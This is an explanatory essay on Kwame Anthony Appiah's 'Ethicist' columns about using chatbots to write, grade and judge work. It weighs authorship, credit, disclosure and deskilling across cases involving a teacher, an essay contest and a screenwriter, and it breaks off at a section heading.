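# Kwame Anthony Appiah's "Ethicist" replies on writing with chatbots and disclosing AI help

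## The column, its author and the replies on AI

"The Ethicist" is an advice column in *The New York Times Magazine* about readers' moral questions. The humorist Randy Cohen wrote it from 1999 to 2011. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, has written it since 2015, according to Current Affairs' *The Bourgeois Morality of 'The Ethicist'* (2024). Since 2023, some of the letters have been about chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that write text in response to typed requests. The letter writers ask whether they may have a chatbot write or grade something for them, or what to do about someone who already has.

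The column of 24 May 2024 in The New York Times Magazine's *The Ethicist* (2024) opens with a letter from a schoolteacher, signed "Name Withheld". Appiah's reply follows under the line "From the Ethicist". Then, in "Readers Respond", other readers comment on his earlier reply to a retired psychiatrist whom a former patient had contacted 45 years after her treatment ended. Appiah had told the psychiatrist to email her, provided he was confident that it would not harm her. The magazine printed a clinical psychologist's objection to this advice. Anyone can submit a question by email, and the column came out twice a week in 2024, according to National Review's *An Ethically Questionable ‘Ethicist’ at the New York Times* (2024).

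Each reply advises one person about one case. Appiah's answer to the teacher runs to fewer than 300 words. His later answer to a screenwriter is more than twice as long, but a good part of it is jokes about television dialogue. Both give reasons, but neither lays down a general rule about AI and writing. Appiah works from the facts the letter writer supplies. The teacher had not mentioned whether the grading software was any good, so Appiah noted the omission and left the teacher to decide whether it was.

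Readers therefore have to piece together Appiah's general position from several replies, looking for reasons that recur and for pairs of cases where his verdict changes. It is harder to interpret what he leaves out. In his reply to the teacher, he doesn't mention telling students that software graded their essays, perhaps because he sees no duty to tell them or perhaps because the teacher didn't ask.

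The letters are also a narrow sample. Current Affairs complains that the column is full of dilemmas that arise only for people with some wealth and privilege. Whether or not that is a fair criticism of the column, it describes the letters on AI well. They come from a department chair, a schoolteacher, a volunteer at a historical society, a television writer and someone whose partner asks a chatbot about the lease. None comes from an employee whose boss requires the use of a chatbot, or from someone who needs one to write in a second language. Those cases might well involve reasons that the published ones don't.

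### Appiah on roles and honesty

Appiah was born in London in 1954. He took a doctorate at Cambridge with a thesis on conditional sentences, and taught at Yale, Cornell, Harvard, Princeton and other universities before New York University. His early work was in the philosophy of language. His later books are mostly about ethics, race and identity, and three of them have some bearing on the letters about chatbots. *Experiments in Ethics* (2008) argues that moral philosophy needs facts about how people actually think and behave. *The Honor Code* (2010) treats honour as a right to respect under a shared code, and separates the respect that equals owe one another from the esteem for which people compete. On this account, a person with a sense of honour wants to deserve respect and not merely to get it, which is a natural starting point for thinking about a prize won with a chatbot's help. *The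 Lies That Bind* (2018) argues that a social label, such as a nationality or a class, brings norms for how its bearers should act and expectations about how others will treat them. Applying that idea to "teacher" or "screenwriter" is a small inference from the book.

The columns are a more direct guide. In the psychiatrist's case, as quoted in The New York Times Magazine, Appiah started from the professional associations' rules and noted that they concern sexual relationships. He then considered the rules' purpose, which is to protect patients from exploitation, and asked whether a friendly correspondence would do that kind of harm. So he accepts that the role has duties, but interprets them according to their purpose.

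Two replies on honesty, which the Italian weekly *Internazionale* translated in 2026, are useful even in the one-line summaries on its author page, *Kwame Anthony Appiah*. One reader asked about pretending to admire an artist friend's work. Appiah replied that buying the paintings, and letting the friend think them good, might deny her the feedback she needs to make a reasonable decision about her future. Another reader asked whether to tell a mother of a suspicion that the father had been gay. Appiah replied that nobody can be guilty of hiding a truth they do not possess. The first reply explains what is wrong with a false impression. The friend will make her choice on bad information, even if the reader misled her by buying the paintings and never told a lie.

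The critic in National Review thinks Appiah gives personal autonomy too much weight. Even if that is right, Appiah would not necessarily side with someone who wants to keep quiet about using AI, because the painter's autonomy is also at stake and is a reason to be candid.

### The replies in order

Five replies deal with AI and writing or with related uses of chatbots. Kip Currier, who blogs about ethics and copyright, gives the dates of the two 2025 replies. *I'm a Screenwriter. Is It All Right if I Use A.I.?* (Currier, 2025) excerpts the later one.

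- 16 July 2023, the date in print. Appiah (2023), in *Can I Use ChatGPT for the Tedious Parts of My Job?*, answers a professor at a small college who usually loves to write and has just become chair of the English department. A library record preserves the title, the date and the opening words of the letter, and none of the reply.
- 24 May 2024. Appiah (2024), in *Can I Use A.I. to Grade My Students’ Papers?*, answers a junior-high-school English teacher who asks whether it is hypocritical to let software grade essays that the students had to write without AI. The National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado has reposted the letter and reply in full, with permission.
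- 10 September 2025. The title has two parts, "An Essay Contest Winner Used A.I." and "Should She Return the $1,000 Award?" A volunteer at a local historical society asks what to do now that the committee believes a scholarship winner almost certainly used AI. Currier reproduces the letter without the reply.
- 4 October 2025, "I'm a Screenwriter. Is It All Right if I Use A.I.?" A television writer asks what ethical line it would cross to put scenes by ChatGPT into a script. A member of a writers' forum, Mel L, in *To AI or not to AI*, copied out the whole column, and the letter there matches Currier's excerpt.
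- 15 October 2026, the date of an Italian translation. Appiah (2026), in *Come posso dire al mio compagno che la sua dipendenza dall’ia*, answers someone whose partner consults ChatGPT or Claude before almost every decision, and who asks how to say that this is damaging the relationship. The letter and reply are complete, in Gigi Cavallo's Italian, but with neither the English title nor the date of the original.

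The date of that last original is unknown. *Internazionale* ran its version of the screenwriter column on 29 January 2026, almost four months after the English one. The same delay would put the original of the letter about the partner around June 2026, but this estimate is weak because it rests on a single interval.

These texts vary in their value as evidence. The replies to the teacher and the screenwriter are in Appiah's own English, so their wording can be read closely. Any English version of the reply about the partner is a translation of a translation, which makes it good evidence for the argument but poor evidence for the phrasing. The titles of the columns about the department chair and the essay contest, such as "Should She Return the $1,000 Award?", show what readers asked but not what Appiah answered.

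There may be other replies on the subject. None of the columns that Internazionale translated between February and June 2026 is about AI, but the magazine ran roughly one a fortnight, so it translated only some of Appiah's columns.

At least one website also publishes machine imitations of Appiah's replies, which are not evidence of what he thinks, even if they sound plausible. Christian Terwiesch, Lennart Meincke and Gideon Nave took 20 dilemmas from the column and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, answer them too. In the abstract, which Currier reprints, they report that online participants, business students and a panel of academics and clergy found the two sets of advice about equally useful. When forced to choose, the online participants preferred the machine's advice 60% of the time, while the other two groups had no significant preference. The judges rated usefulness and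 did not try to identify Appiah's replies, but the results suggest that readers can't rely on the quality of a reply to tell who wrote it.

### Four questions about one letter of reference

The screenwriter asks about plagiarism, theft and misrepresentation. The historical-society volunteer goes from the use of AI to dishonesty to giving back the money. Letters like these mix several questions, and an invented case helps to separate them.

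Suppose Ruth Adler, a chemistry lecturer, has promised a reference to Tom, a former student applying for a master's course. She types four facts into a chatbot: the dates, his grade, his project on water filters, and that he was always on time. The chatbot returns a fluent page describing Tom as one of the most gifted students she has taught. Adler changes two words, signs it and sends it.

Being the author of a text makes a person responsible for it and entitled to credit for it. In an interview with Miller (2026), *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm treats authorship as a matter of degree. Your claim to it weakens as you do less and the AI does more. He doesn't think the AI becomes the author instead, so on his view some texts will have no author. The journal *Ethics* also doesn't count AI tools as authors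 or co-authors, under a policy that Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) reprints. By Nyholm's measure, Adler's letter comes close to having no author.

But if the letter says Tom won a prize he didn't, the university will rightly complain to Adler. Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, holds that writers who use AI stay responsible for the result, just as they can't blame a human assistant for a published error. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) sets out his argument. This is compatible with what Nyholm says, but it separates two parts of authorship, because Adler is answerable for the whole letter and deserves praise for hardly any of it. A defence of AI writing based on the writer's accountability, like part of Appiah's reply to the screenwriter, may therefore not settle whether the writer deserves praise.

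A message is sincere when it expresses what its sender thinks or feels, and this depends little on who chose the words. Adler's letter is sincere if she reads "one of the most gifted" and agrees. If she thinks Tom was merely reliable, the letter is insincere, and it would be just as insincere if she had typed every word herself. The chatbot does make insincerity easier, because it offers praise she would not have come up with and she only has to leave it in.

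Credit is the praise, prize, pay or reputation that someone receives for having made a text. Not much of it is at stake in a reference, though Tom might bring Adler flowers to thank her for an evening's work when the letter took her four minutes. In an essay contest, credit is the whole point. Van Oosterum's test, in Weinberg, is whether it would be acceptable to ask a human to do the same job. Writers generally may not take credit for another person's work, so by this test they generally may not take credit for a chatbot's. They may have an assistant transcribe interviews, suggest cuts or do a final fact check. Adler could therefore let the chatbot trim a reference that she had drafted. Whether she may sign one that it drafted is less clear, because people disagree about whether referees may sign letters written by an assistant or even the student, as some already do.

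A chatbot can also get credit for advice that a person gave first. In the letter about the partner, which Appiah answers, the writer had advised the partner about a difficult period at work. A few days later, the partner praised ChatGPT for making exactly the same points.

An admissions tutor may have 200 references to read. A long, warm, specific letter used to take a referee an hour to write, and the tutor may see that effort as a sign of how highly the referee rates the student. If so, Adler has misled the tutor even if every sentence is true. This is misrepresentation, which means leading others to a false belief about who or what produced a text, by statement or by silence. It matters because the tutor is making a decision based on bad information, which is also why the false praise mattered to the painter.

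Disclosure means telling the reader of a text that AI helped to produce it. One line at the foot of the letter would correct the false belief. It would not make the letter sincere, because a reference that overrates Tom would still overrate him. Disclosure is also not always needed. If the tutor assumes that every referee now drafts with a chatbot, Adler misleads nobody by not mentioning it. What she owes the tutor thus depends on what tutors have come to expect, which can change from year to year even if she keeps writing references the same way.

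Appiah also raises a worry outside the four questions, about how the tool affects the person who uses it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a tool now does the work that exercised it. In the 2026 reply, he singles out a grave form, constitutive deskilling, which is the loss of a capacity essential to moral or intellectual life, such as judgment or empathy. Adler, who has written hundreds of references, risks little by skipping one, but a student who has never learned to write an argument risks more. Appiah relies on much the same contrast when he tells the teacher that grading with AI need not be hypocritical.

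## Routine work writing and the grading of essays

### The department chair's letter

In his column of 16 July 2023, Appiah answered the new chair of an English department, who found parts of the job tedious and wondered about giving them to ChatGPT. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, used the letter as one of the 20 dilemmas in their contest between Appiah and GPT-4. According to their one-line summary, the tasks were administrative and the chair asked about both ethics and "citation requirements". Neither the study nor the library record includes Appiah's reply, so they don't show what he advised, why, or whether he mentioned disclosure. The study also omits the scores the reply received. His reply to the schoolteacher can't be used in its place, because it concerns a different job and came ten months later.

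The chair's question about citation is still useful. In a scholarly article, a citation credits a source and lets readers check it. A notice about room bookings has little need of either, because nobody is looking to credit its author and anyone can check the room. But chairs also write evaluations of junior colleagues, and Van Oosterum's test of whether you could ask a human to do the same job shows why those are different. A chair may ask an office assistant to draft the notice, but asking the assistant to write the evaluation gives away the judgment that the college wanted from the chair. How tedious the task is makes no difference, and the evaluation may well be more tedious than the notice.

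The principle that Weinberg quotes from van Oosterum holds only "other things equal", and confidentiality may differ between a human helper and a chatbot. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the editor of the journal *Ethics* objects to uploading submitted manuscripts to ChatGPT on the ground that the service keeps the files and trains its models on them. Services differ in their terms, but a chair with a personnel file has the same reason to check them, and may find that a discreet assistant is an acceptable helper when a chatbot isn't.

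The etiquette of AI in official writing was still unsettled when the chair wrote. Derek Bruff, in *On ChatGPT, Boilerplate, and Ghost Writing*, discusses an email from Vanderbilt University earlier in 2023 that cited ChatGPT. Readers thought it wildly inappropriate to use a chatbot for that kind of message, and some professors had reacted similarly to students' use of it a few months before. Bruff suspected that administrators would now avoid ChatGPT for certain kinds of communication. Readers objected even though the email disclosed ChatGPT's role, so a chair who cites the chatbot may still have used it for the wrong task.

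### The teacher's charge of hypocrisy

The teacher whose letter ran in May 2024 also calls part of the job tedious, but asks mainly about fairness to the students, who are about 13. More of them had been using AI to cheat on writing assignments, and the English department believed they would become better writers only through practice. The department assigned an argumentative essay, broke the work into steps and gave it several days of class time and homework. Every student signed a contract not to use AI, and parents promised to monitor the work at home, but many students used AI anyway.

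Some of the letter writer's fellow teachers were using AI themselves. They loaded their grading rubric into an AI platform, and students uploaded their essays to it. The platform gave students feedback to use in revising before final submission. It graded the papers within minutes, and the teachers copied the grades into their roll books. The letter writer, who spends many hours grading by hand, finds this hypocritical.

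Appiah answers by looking at what each task is for. Students write essays to get better at writing and thinking, so having software draft the essay defeats the assignment. Teachers grade essays to tell students how good their work is and how to improve it. Software may do that perfectly well, and this teacher doesn't need practice at grading.

On Appiah's account, the rule is to use AI where it serves the students and to avoid it where it doesn't, and a teacher can follow that rule while grading with software. The teacher would be a hypocrite if the rule were that nobody at the school may use AI. Similarly, a running coach can cycle beside the team even though the runners would get less fit if they cycled too, because the coach isn't there to get fit. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, also reads the reply as distinguishing the student, who is trying to learn, from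 the teacher, who is trying to support learning.

The argument depends on who is grading. Trainees in a first teaching job need practice at reading essays and working out what is wrong with them, so the same reasoning would count against their using the software.

Appiah's argument also doesn't support everything in the contract. The students had promised to use no AI assistance, yet the platform gave them AI feedback to revise with. Neither the teacher nor Appiah remarks on this. By his reasoning the feedback may be harmless or even good, because a student who responds to criticism is still practising. He defends only discouraging students from using AI to *draft* their essays. A contract based on his argument would forbid that and spell out which other kinds of help are acceptable.

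### Appiah's conditions

Appiah approves of the grading platform only if it reliably appraises and diagnoses the writing and gives these students the explanation and guidance they need. He mentions the hope that software will grade consistently, without the fatigue and expectations that influence human graders. If this platform falls short, he adds, it might be good enough in a year or two.

According to Tech & Learning's *AI Is Getting Better At Grading. Should Teachers Use It To Grade?*, which discusses the column, grading tools can now match human accuracy and consistency on certain topics and in certain situations. The teacher would still need to know whether that includes grading argumentative essays by 13-year-olds. Matching a human's grades would also meet only part of Appiah's condition, since a platform could award the right mark but explain it badly.

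He then tells the teacher to review the annotated essays, check that the output seems right, and note issues to raise in class. The colleagues may not be doing this, since the letter says that they transfer the platform's grades but not whether they read the essays first. Appiah may therefore be defending a more careful practice than the one the teacher complained about.

Careful review uses up some of the time that the software saves. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 120 essays works for 20 hours. If reading and checking an annotated essay takes four minutes, the job still takes eight hours. The software's grade may also bias the check, because a teacher who sees a B-minus before reading the essay may look for reasons to give one. Appiah counts teachers' expectations among the drawbacks of hand grading, and the software's grade creates a new expectation. Teachers could avoid this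 by reading each essay before they look at the grade, but they would save less time.

Appiah suggests that the hours left over might be better spent on other things, by which he means better for the students. This suggestion is milder than his demand for a platform that works. The teacher had also asked about saving "my sanity", but Appiah doesn't say whether the teacher may spend some of the hours resting.

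### Undivided attention

Another of the teacher's reasons for grading by hand is that a student who makes an effort should have "my undivided attention". This reason has little to do with hypocrisy, because a teacher who cared about attention would still object to the platform even if the school ended the double standard by letting students use AI too.

Appiah responds that, if the platform is good enough, he doesn't see why the teacher must do all the grading alone. This is a strong answer if a teacher's attention matters because it produces good feedback. Teachers' attention also fades as they grade. Schwartz (2025), in *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?*, describes Heather Van Otterloo, a middle-school English teacher who tires about halfway through a stack of essays and might then skip a comment she would have written 17 papers earlier, or mark a little more leniently. In past years,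 the hours of grading at home also limited how many writing assignments she set. If students learn to write by practising, as both Appiah and the letter writer believe, setting fewer assignments is a serious drawback of grading by hand that the letter writer doesn't take into account.

But perhaps the teacher thinks that students deserve attention for their effort, whatever good it does them. An argumentative essay is an attempt to convince somebody, so a student who spends a week on one and then learns that no person read it has some reason to feel let down, even if the comments were excellent. Appiah doesn't address this directly, but his instruction to review the essays gives each student a human reader, though probably a hurried one. He says only that there are parts of teaching nobody but the teacher can do. He could have added that the teacher might use the saved hours to talk to students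 about their essays, which may reward effort better than notes in a margin.

The teacher's principle is also hard to apply. It covers students who make an effort, but many of the teacher's students had let AI do some of the work. A teacher who can't tell which ones did would have to read every essay closely to be sure of treating the honest students properly.

The editor of *Ethics* sets a stricter standard for academic referees. Under the guidelines, as Daily Nous reports them, reviewers have a professional responsibility to form independent assessments and should not use AI to help generate them. Checking that you agree with a machine's assessment doesn't meet that standard. A final grade is a bit like a referee's verdict, since it goes on a record and can affect what happens to the student next, while comments on a draft are more like coaching. A teacher could therefore let the platform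 comment on drafts but decide the final grade alone, a compromise that Appiah doesn't consider.

He also doesn't discuss whether the teacher should tell students how their essays were graded. These students had uploaded their essays, so they knew software was involved, but they may not have known whether a teacher would also read them. Students elsewhere may know less. *Assigned by AI*, a discussion case from the Prindle Institute, describes two students, Carter and Andre, who run their professor's feedback through detection software, which flags it as written by ChatGPT. They feel cheated, and wonder whether ChatGPT is also setting their grades and why they should bother writing their own essays.

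The case doesn't show how students usually react, but it suggests a reason for disclosure that fits Appiah's argument. A teacher who announces the arrangement can explain that students need to practice writing, while the teacher doesn't need to practice grading. Carter and Andre found out on their own, without that explanation, and the professor's conduct looked like a double standard.

### Why students should write their own essays

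Appiah tells the teacher that writing and thinking improve with practice, "as with many other skills", but he doesn't explain why a student should want this skill when a chatbot is always available. The philosophers Aylsworth and Castro (2024) try to explain this in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* They discuss papers in which a student gives or evaluates reasons for a non-trivial conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong. The junior-high essay seems to be a paper of this kind. Their main example is an undergraduate, but they don't restrict the argument to undergraduates.

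Aylsworth and Castro think the usual explanations of why students should write their own papers are incomplete. One is that using a chatbot is cheating, but that depends on the instructor's rules. Some instructors, like Ethan Mollick at the Wharton School, let students use ChatGPT if they are honest about how they used it. Aylsworth and Castro believe students would still have a reason to write their own papers even if every instructor did the same.

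Another explanation, close to Appiah's, is that students would lose an ability or never develop it. Aylsworth and Castro have some sympathy with this, but point out that people give up abilities all the time, often for good reason. Schoolteachers used to warn that pupils wouldn't always have a calculator, and now nearly everyone carries one. Before the Greeks had an alphabet, people passed down the 12,109 lines of the *Odyssey* by memory, an ability that few people today have or think schools should teach.

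Their own explanation comes from Kantian ethics. They hold that you have a moral duty to respect your own humanity, meaning your capacity to set and pursue your own ends, and that writing a humanities paper helps develop this capacity. The duty applies whatever else you want, even if you care only about passing or expect to work in an office where chatbots write everything. To fulfil it by writing, students must come up with the ideas and put them into their own words. They may use a spellchecker, but a student who types what a classmate dictates hasn't written the paper.

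Appiah gives the teacher a reason to have a rule, while Aylsworth and Castro give the student a reason to write that would still hold if the school dropped the rule. That would be useful in a class where many students had already broken a signed contract. But their premise, that you can have a duty to yourself, is more controversial than his. You can usually release other people from their duties to you, so some philosophers doubt that a duty to yourself could be binding, since you could presumably release yourself whenever you liked. The idea is also a demanding one for a 13-year-old. Appiah needs only the claim that practice improves writing and thinking, which the teacher already accepts. This is enough to answer the teacher, but it wouldn't satisfy a student who asks what the practice is for.

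Aylsworth and Castro also make students' reasons for doing their own writing depend on the teaching. They limit their argument to well-designed papers that will receive constructive criticism, and they stress that instructors need institutional support to provide it. If they are right, the teacher's two problems are connected, because careless grading, by software or by a tired human, would weaken the case for making students do their own writing. Good software might strengthen that case if it allowed the school to set more essays and give useful comments on all of them.

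The philosophy department at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, restricts AI more than Appiah's argument would. *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use* (Weinberg, 2026) reprints the department's policy, which forbids deliberate use of AI in philosophy courses "in any capacity and for any purpose", including summarising readings, brainstorming, editing and even compiling a bibliography. The department justifies the ban by saying that philosophy cultivates the abilities to think, read, write, speak, reason and live ethically, and that AI undermines all of them.

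This is easy to believe for some of the banned uses. Summarising a difficult reading is good practice for a philosophy student, but compiling a bibliography is much less so, and Appiah's argument gives little reason to ban AI from it. Aylsworth and Castro are closer to the department's position, since they think students should generally avoid chatbots even for brainstorming, outlining and rephrasing. Shane Ewegen, a professor in the department, said it also wanted to avoid having six AI policies that contradicted each other. A commenter on Weinberg's post doubted that anyone could enforce the ban, but others replied that it would still clarify expectations and might change students' habits.

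The ban currently covers the philosophy faculty too, so students there don't face a double standard. But the professors don't seem to believe that teachers must always follow the rules that apply to their students. Ewegen told Weinberg that none of them use AI or want to, and that they wouldn't impose the ban on a new colleague.

Ewegen has also led a faculty campaign for the college to divest from AI companies. The campaign's letter calls the technology too dangerous and unpredictable for the college to use safely, and cites the college's commitment to protecting the environment. A professor who banned AI for those reasons and then graded with it could be accused of hypocrisy, because the dangers and environmental harm remain when a teacher uses it. Appiah could clear the junior-high teacher of hypocrisy because the school had banned AI for a reason that applied only to the students.

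## Credit for prize essays and screenplays written with AI

### The historical society's suspicion

In September 2025, Appiah answered a letter from a volunteer at a local historical society who was a little less sure than the schoolteacher that students had used AI. The volunteer wrote that the society gives a $1,000 scholarship each year to two high-school students for essays about a meaningful experience with a historical site. This time the essays were much better than usual. After announcing the winners, the committee concluded that one of them, along with other entrants, had almost certainly used AI. The volunteer wanted to tell the society's teacher liaison and thought someone should confront the winner, who might then confess and return the award.

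Currier (2025), in *An Essay Contest Winner Used A.I. Should She Return the $1,000 Award?*, reproduces only the letter, not Appiah's advice. The letter raises questions about proof, the contest's rules, confronting the student and fairness to the other entrants, some of which other writers have discussed.

The column's title states as fact that the winner used AI. Currier calls the suspicion "totally speculative", which may go too far the other way, since the committee may have had evidence that the volunteer doesn't describe. The only evidence in the letter is the improvement in quality. That suggests some entrants had help but doesn't show which ones, since judging by quality would also cast suspicion on the best honest writers.

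Detection software might not help much. Suppose 50 students enter and ten of them used AI. The software catches nine of the ten but also flags two of the 40 honest students, or one in 20. If the committee accused all 11 flagged students, nearly one in five accusations would be false.

Accusations of AI use can harm writers before anyone proves them. Piacenza (2026), in *Il triste dibattito sullo scrivere con l’IA*, describes the case of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian whose first novel had sold 40,000 copies in France and was in the running for the Goncourt, a leading French literary prize. An anonymous account on X posted that AI had written almost the whole book. Samuel Fitoussi, a commentator at *Le Figaro*, repeated the accusation and later revealed that he helped run the account. The book lost its place on the prize list. In another case, 14 American publishers competed for a thriller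 by Jerry Falade, and Minotaur, part of Macmillan, bought it for more than two million dollars. According to Domani's *Cosa dice di noi un romanzo (forse) scritto con l’Ia*, the book never reached the shops because of a suspicion that AI had written at least part of it. Falade denies this, and the newspaper acknowledges that it may be a false positive.

How sure the committee needs to be depends on what it plans to do. It can warn the teacher liaison that several entries looked machine-written without naming anyone. Naming the winner is more serious, because she could get into trouble at school over a contest the school may not run. The committee would need even better evidence to demand the money back.

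Asking her how she wrote the essay needs little justification, provided it is a real question. She could talk about the site and perhaps produce notes or an early draft. This would be a better test of whether she had the experience than of who chose the words, since a student who visited a battlefield and had a chatbot write it up could answer every question about the battlefield. The volunteer plans to confront her in the hope of a confession, which takes the answer for granted. A frightened teenager might hand back the money whether or not she had done anything wrong.

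### What the prize was for

The volunteer calls the winner dishonest but doesn't mention any rule against AI. Some contests have one. The Ethics Centre's *On plagiarism, fairness and AI*, itself an entry in an essay contest that bans AI, sets out a common argument for such bans. The argument is that it is good to reward people for consistent effort, and that AI is unfair to them because it lets others get equally good results with hardly any.

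The author finds this argument somewhat weak, because unfairness is everywhere in life. But a contest that can't give every entrant the same schooling or free time can still reject an essay written by an entrant's father. The problem with the argument is its premise about effort. Judges normally reward the better essay, however long it took, so a gifted student who writes the winning essay in an hour hasn't cheated anyone who spent a week on theirs.

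A better argument is based on whose work the essay is. In an article from the Prindle Institute, a teacher gives Fiona an A because he is friends with her father, and fails Alejandro, who deserves the A. The author concludes that a grade should depend only on the quality of the student's work. By that standard, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay shouldn't pass, however good it is, because the work isn't hers. The author then asks whether the AI should get the grade instead. One possible answer draws on Nyholm's idea that some texts have no author. If nobody wrote the essay in the full sense, the committee may not owe anyone the prize.

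Entrants can work out much of what help is allowed without a rule about AI. They know that an older sister mustn't write the essay, even if the society never forbade it. They may also reasonably think she can correct the spelling or tell them the opening is dull. "Used AI" covers both kinds of help, so the committee needs to find out which kind the winner had before calling the winner dishonest. If the contest had banned AI outright, even help with spelling would have broken the rules, though it would hardly have made the essay someone else's.

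The subject of this contest matters too. If the chatbot made up the visit, the winner deceived the committee about the very thing it had asked for, and disclosing the use of AI would not have corrected that. If the chatbot turned her description of a real visit into good prose, the society would have to decide whether it had meant to reward her experience or the prose, which wasn't hers.

If the student who came third wrote unaided, the winner's use of a chatbot may have deprived them of a scholarship. But the volunteer suspects other entrants too, so the committee can't simply pass the money down the list. It would have to examine the next student as closely as the winner, and judging by the letter, it might be no better off. It could let the awards stand, give an extra one to the best entrant it has no reason to doubt, and publish a rule on AI before the next contest. That would cost another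 $1,000 and might let a cheat keep her prize, but the society wouldn't have to accuse a teenager on a guess.

### The screenwriter's three uses

In his comments on the contest, Currier asks readers whether their views change across a long list of examples, including a song for a musical that the reader is creating and a song for a drug company's advertisement. Theatregoers look in the programme to see who wrote the musical, but hardly anyone wonders who wrote the jingle. Television scripts resemble both, because the writer is credited on screen and the studio has ordered a product that it needs by a certain date.

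The television writer whose letter ran in October 2025 first used ChatGPT to research historical and fact-based scripts. The writer then asked it for feedback on scripts and found its notes on consistency, clarity and narrative build extremely helpful. Finally, the writer asked for a couple of scenes. ChatGPT produced them in seconds, and the writer found them funny and emotional, needing only "a few tweaks" before they could go into a screenplay. The writer asks whether using them would be plagiarism, theft or misrepresentation.

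In the column that Mel L copied out, Appiah concludes, "You have no cause to apologize." He first argues that television is already formulaic. Characters keep announcing "We're done here" or sweeping everything off a desk, and people wrote such scenes for generations before chatbots, without many viewers minding. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI would introduce soulless writing to television. But it has little to do with the letter writer's three charges, since even a hackneyed scene can be another writer's work.

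He then describes how three screenwriters he knows use the tools. One brainstorms with a chatbot while working out the main turns of a plot, and finds that it helps him get past obvious ideas. Another had it turn a finished screenplay into a treatment, the prose summary the studio wanted first, and saved days of busywork. The third used it to find cadences that suited a historical figure. None of them had it write scenes for the script, so their example supports the letter writer's first two uses much better than the third use.

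Appiah also explains why these writers don't feel threatened. Suspense keeps people watching, and he thinks AI is bad at it because suspense requires building an emotional arc over several acts and planting details that matter much later. He cites a study in which language models couldn't predict how suspenseful readers would find a piece of writing. That result applies to models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for newer ones. His defence of the letter writer doesn't depend on AI being bad at suspense, though a chatbot that could plan a whole series would leave the writer with much less to do.

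### Plagiarism, theft and misrepresentation

Appiah doesn't go through the three charges in turn, but most of his reasons bear on one or another of them.

On plagiarism, Appiah points out that the letter writer gave the machine their own scripts and explained what the scene had to accomplish dramatically. Both are real contributions, but a magazine editor who sends a contributor some back issues and a detailed brief doesn't become the author of the article. Under the journal *Ethics*'s strict policy, as quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous, taking a generative AI tool's sentences and "presenting them as your own words is plagiarism".

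The word "presenting" gives the screenwriter a defence, because someone who tells the studio which scenes came from ChatGPT isn't presenting them as their own. On this view, the plagiarism charge is mostly a charge of misrepresentation. The rest of the charge is that a scene may closely copy a particular script. Stock lines like "So what was it you wanted to tell me?", which Appiah makes fun of, belong to nobody, but a distinctive exchange may have an owner, and the screenwriter may not recognise it. Appiah's remark that the writer will be accountable for every page settles who takes the blame for such copying but doesn't make it less likely.

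Appiah answers the charge of theft by saying that human creators' work trained the screenwriter too, because every show and script the writer has seen influenced them. A member of Mel L's forum objects that being inspired by others is different from using their words and ideas without permission or payment. The member adds that someone who takes a lot from Hans Christian Andersen should say so in the acknowledgements, while a chatbot uses people's work without permission or acknowledgement. Mel L answers that chatbots would still be controversial even if the companies paid for everything, because writers see chatbots as competitors.

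Mel L may well be right about writers' feelings, but that doesn't answer the objection. Appiah's comparison shows that there is nothing wrong with learning from other people's work. The complaint is about how the companies obtained the work, and a screenwriter who learned the trade from a pirated library would face a similar one. Even if a company wronged the writers whose work it copied, the screenwriter who used its AI didn't do the copying. Another forum member responds by comparing AI to cocaine, since each purchase helps keep the product on the market. That would make the screenwriter a contributor to a wrong, which is bad but isn't theft. Appiah doesn't discuss this possibility.

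Ennen (2025) treats theft and misrepresentation as separate problems in *Let's Get Real*, advice for writers from the book-review magazine *Kirkus*. She believes the models were trained on stolen work, but argues that even if they weren't, prompting ChatGPT to write a novel and passing it off as one's own would still be misrepresentation. Conversely, a screenwriter who tells everyone about using a chatbot misleads nobody but may still be paying a company that took other writers' work.

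On misrepresentation, Appiah says the screenwriter will be on the right side of the Writers Guild of America's rules so long as the writer and the studio or production company both consent. A studio can't consent to something it doesn't know about, so his defence requires the screenwriter to disclose the use of AI, at least to the employer, though he never says so. It isn't clear from the letter whether the studio knew. If it didn't, the reply is much less reassuring than "no cause to apologize" suggests.

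He also suggests telling anyone who asks that every page reads the way the writer wants it to. This may be true even of a page the writer barely touched. The producer who read the page and liked it could say the same, but nobody would call the producer its author for that reason.

Appiah's reply says little about viewers. He says that many of them like familiar stories, but he doesn't ask what they assume when they see a writer's name on the screen. They may assume very little if the show is a soap opera. They might assume more if it's a drama sold as one writer's personal vision, and they could be wrong even if the studio had agreed to the use of AI.

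### What the Writers Guild's rules settle

The guild won its rules on AI by striking. According to *AI and Screenwriting*, a page on a Queen Mary University of London site, the strike began in May 2023, lasted 148 days and involved more than 11,000 writers. It ended with terms on the use of AI in developing scripts, the first such protections in a collective agreement in any creative industry. Appiah takes from the rules the condition that both sides consent. He was writing in October 2025, and unions and studios renegotiate their agreements, so a screenwriter should check the current terms before citing them.

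Ethical argument alone doesn't settle whom the screenwriter must tell about using AI, since reasonable people could say the producer, the other writers on the show, the audience or nobody. An agreement between the guild and the studios gives both parties a definite answer, and each can rely on the other to know it. It can also help other writers. If each writer decided alone, those reluctant to use a chatbot might feel they had to keep up with those who weren't. A shared rule can ease that pressure, though a rule that allows AI by consent won't remove it.

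The agreement can't represent viewers or the novelists whose books the companies used for training, because they had no part in making it. It also doesn't help the historical society, whose entrants had no union and, as far as the letter shows, no rule about using AI.

In the *Linee guida degli sceneggiatori italiani sull’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a proposal on the website of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, Italian screenwriters describe their work as part of the country's cultural heritage and say Italy shouldn't hand it over wholesale to AI companies or global streaming services without careful regulation. They call the guidelines provisional because the technology changes so fast. Their first point on general use is that AI can't count as an author. This rules out a credit for ChatGPT but doesn't show that the person who used it deserves all the credit.

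### Van Oosterum's comparison with human helpers

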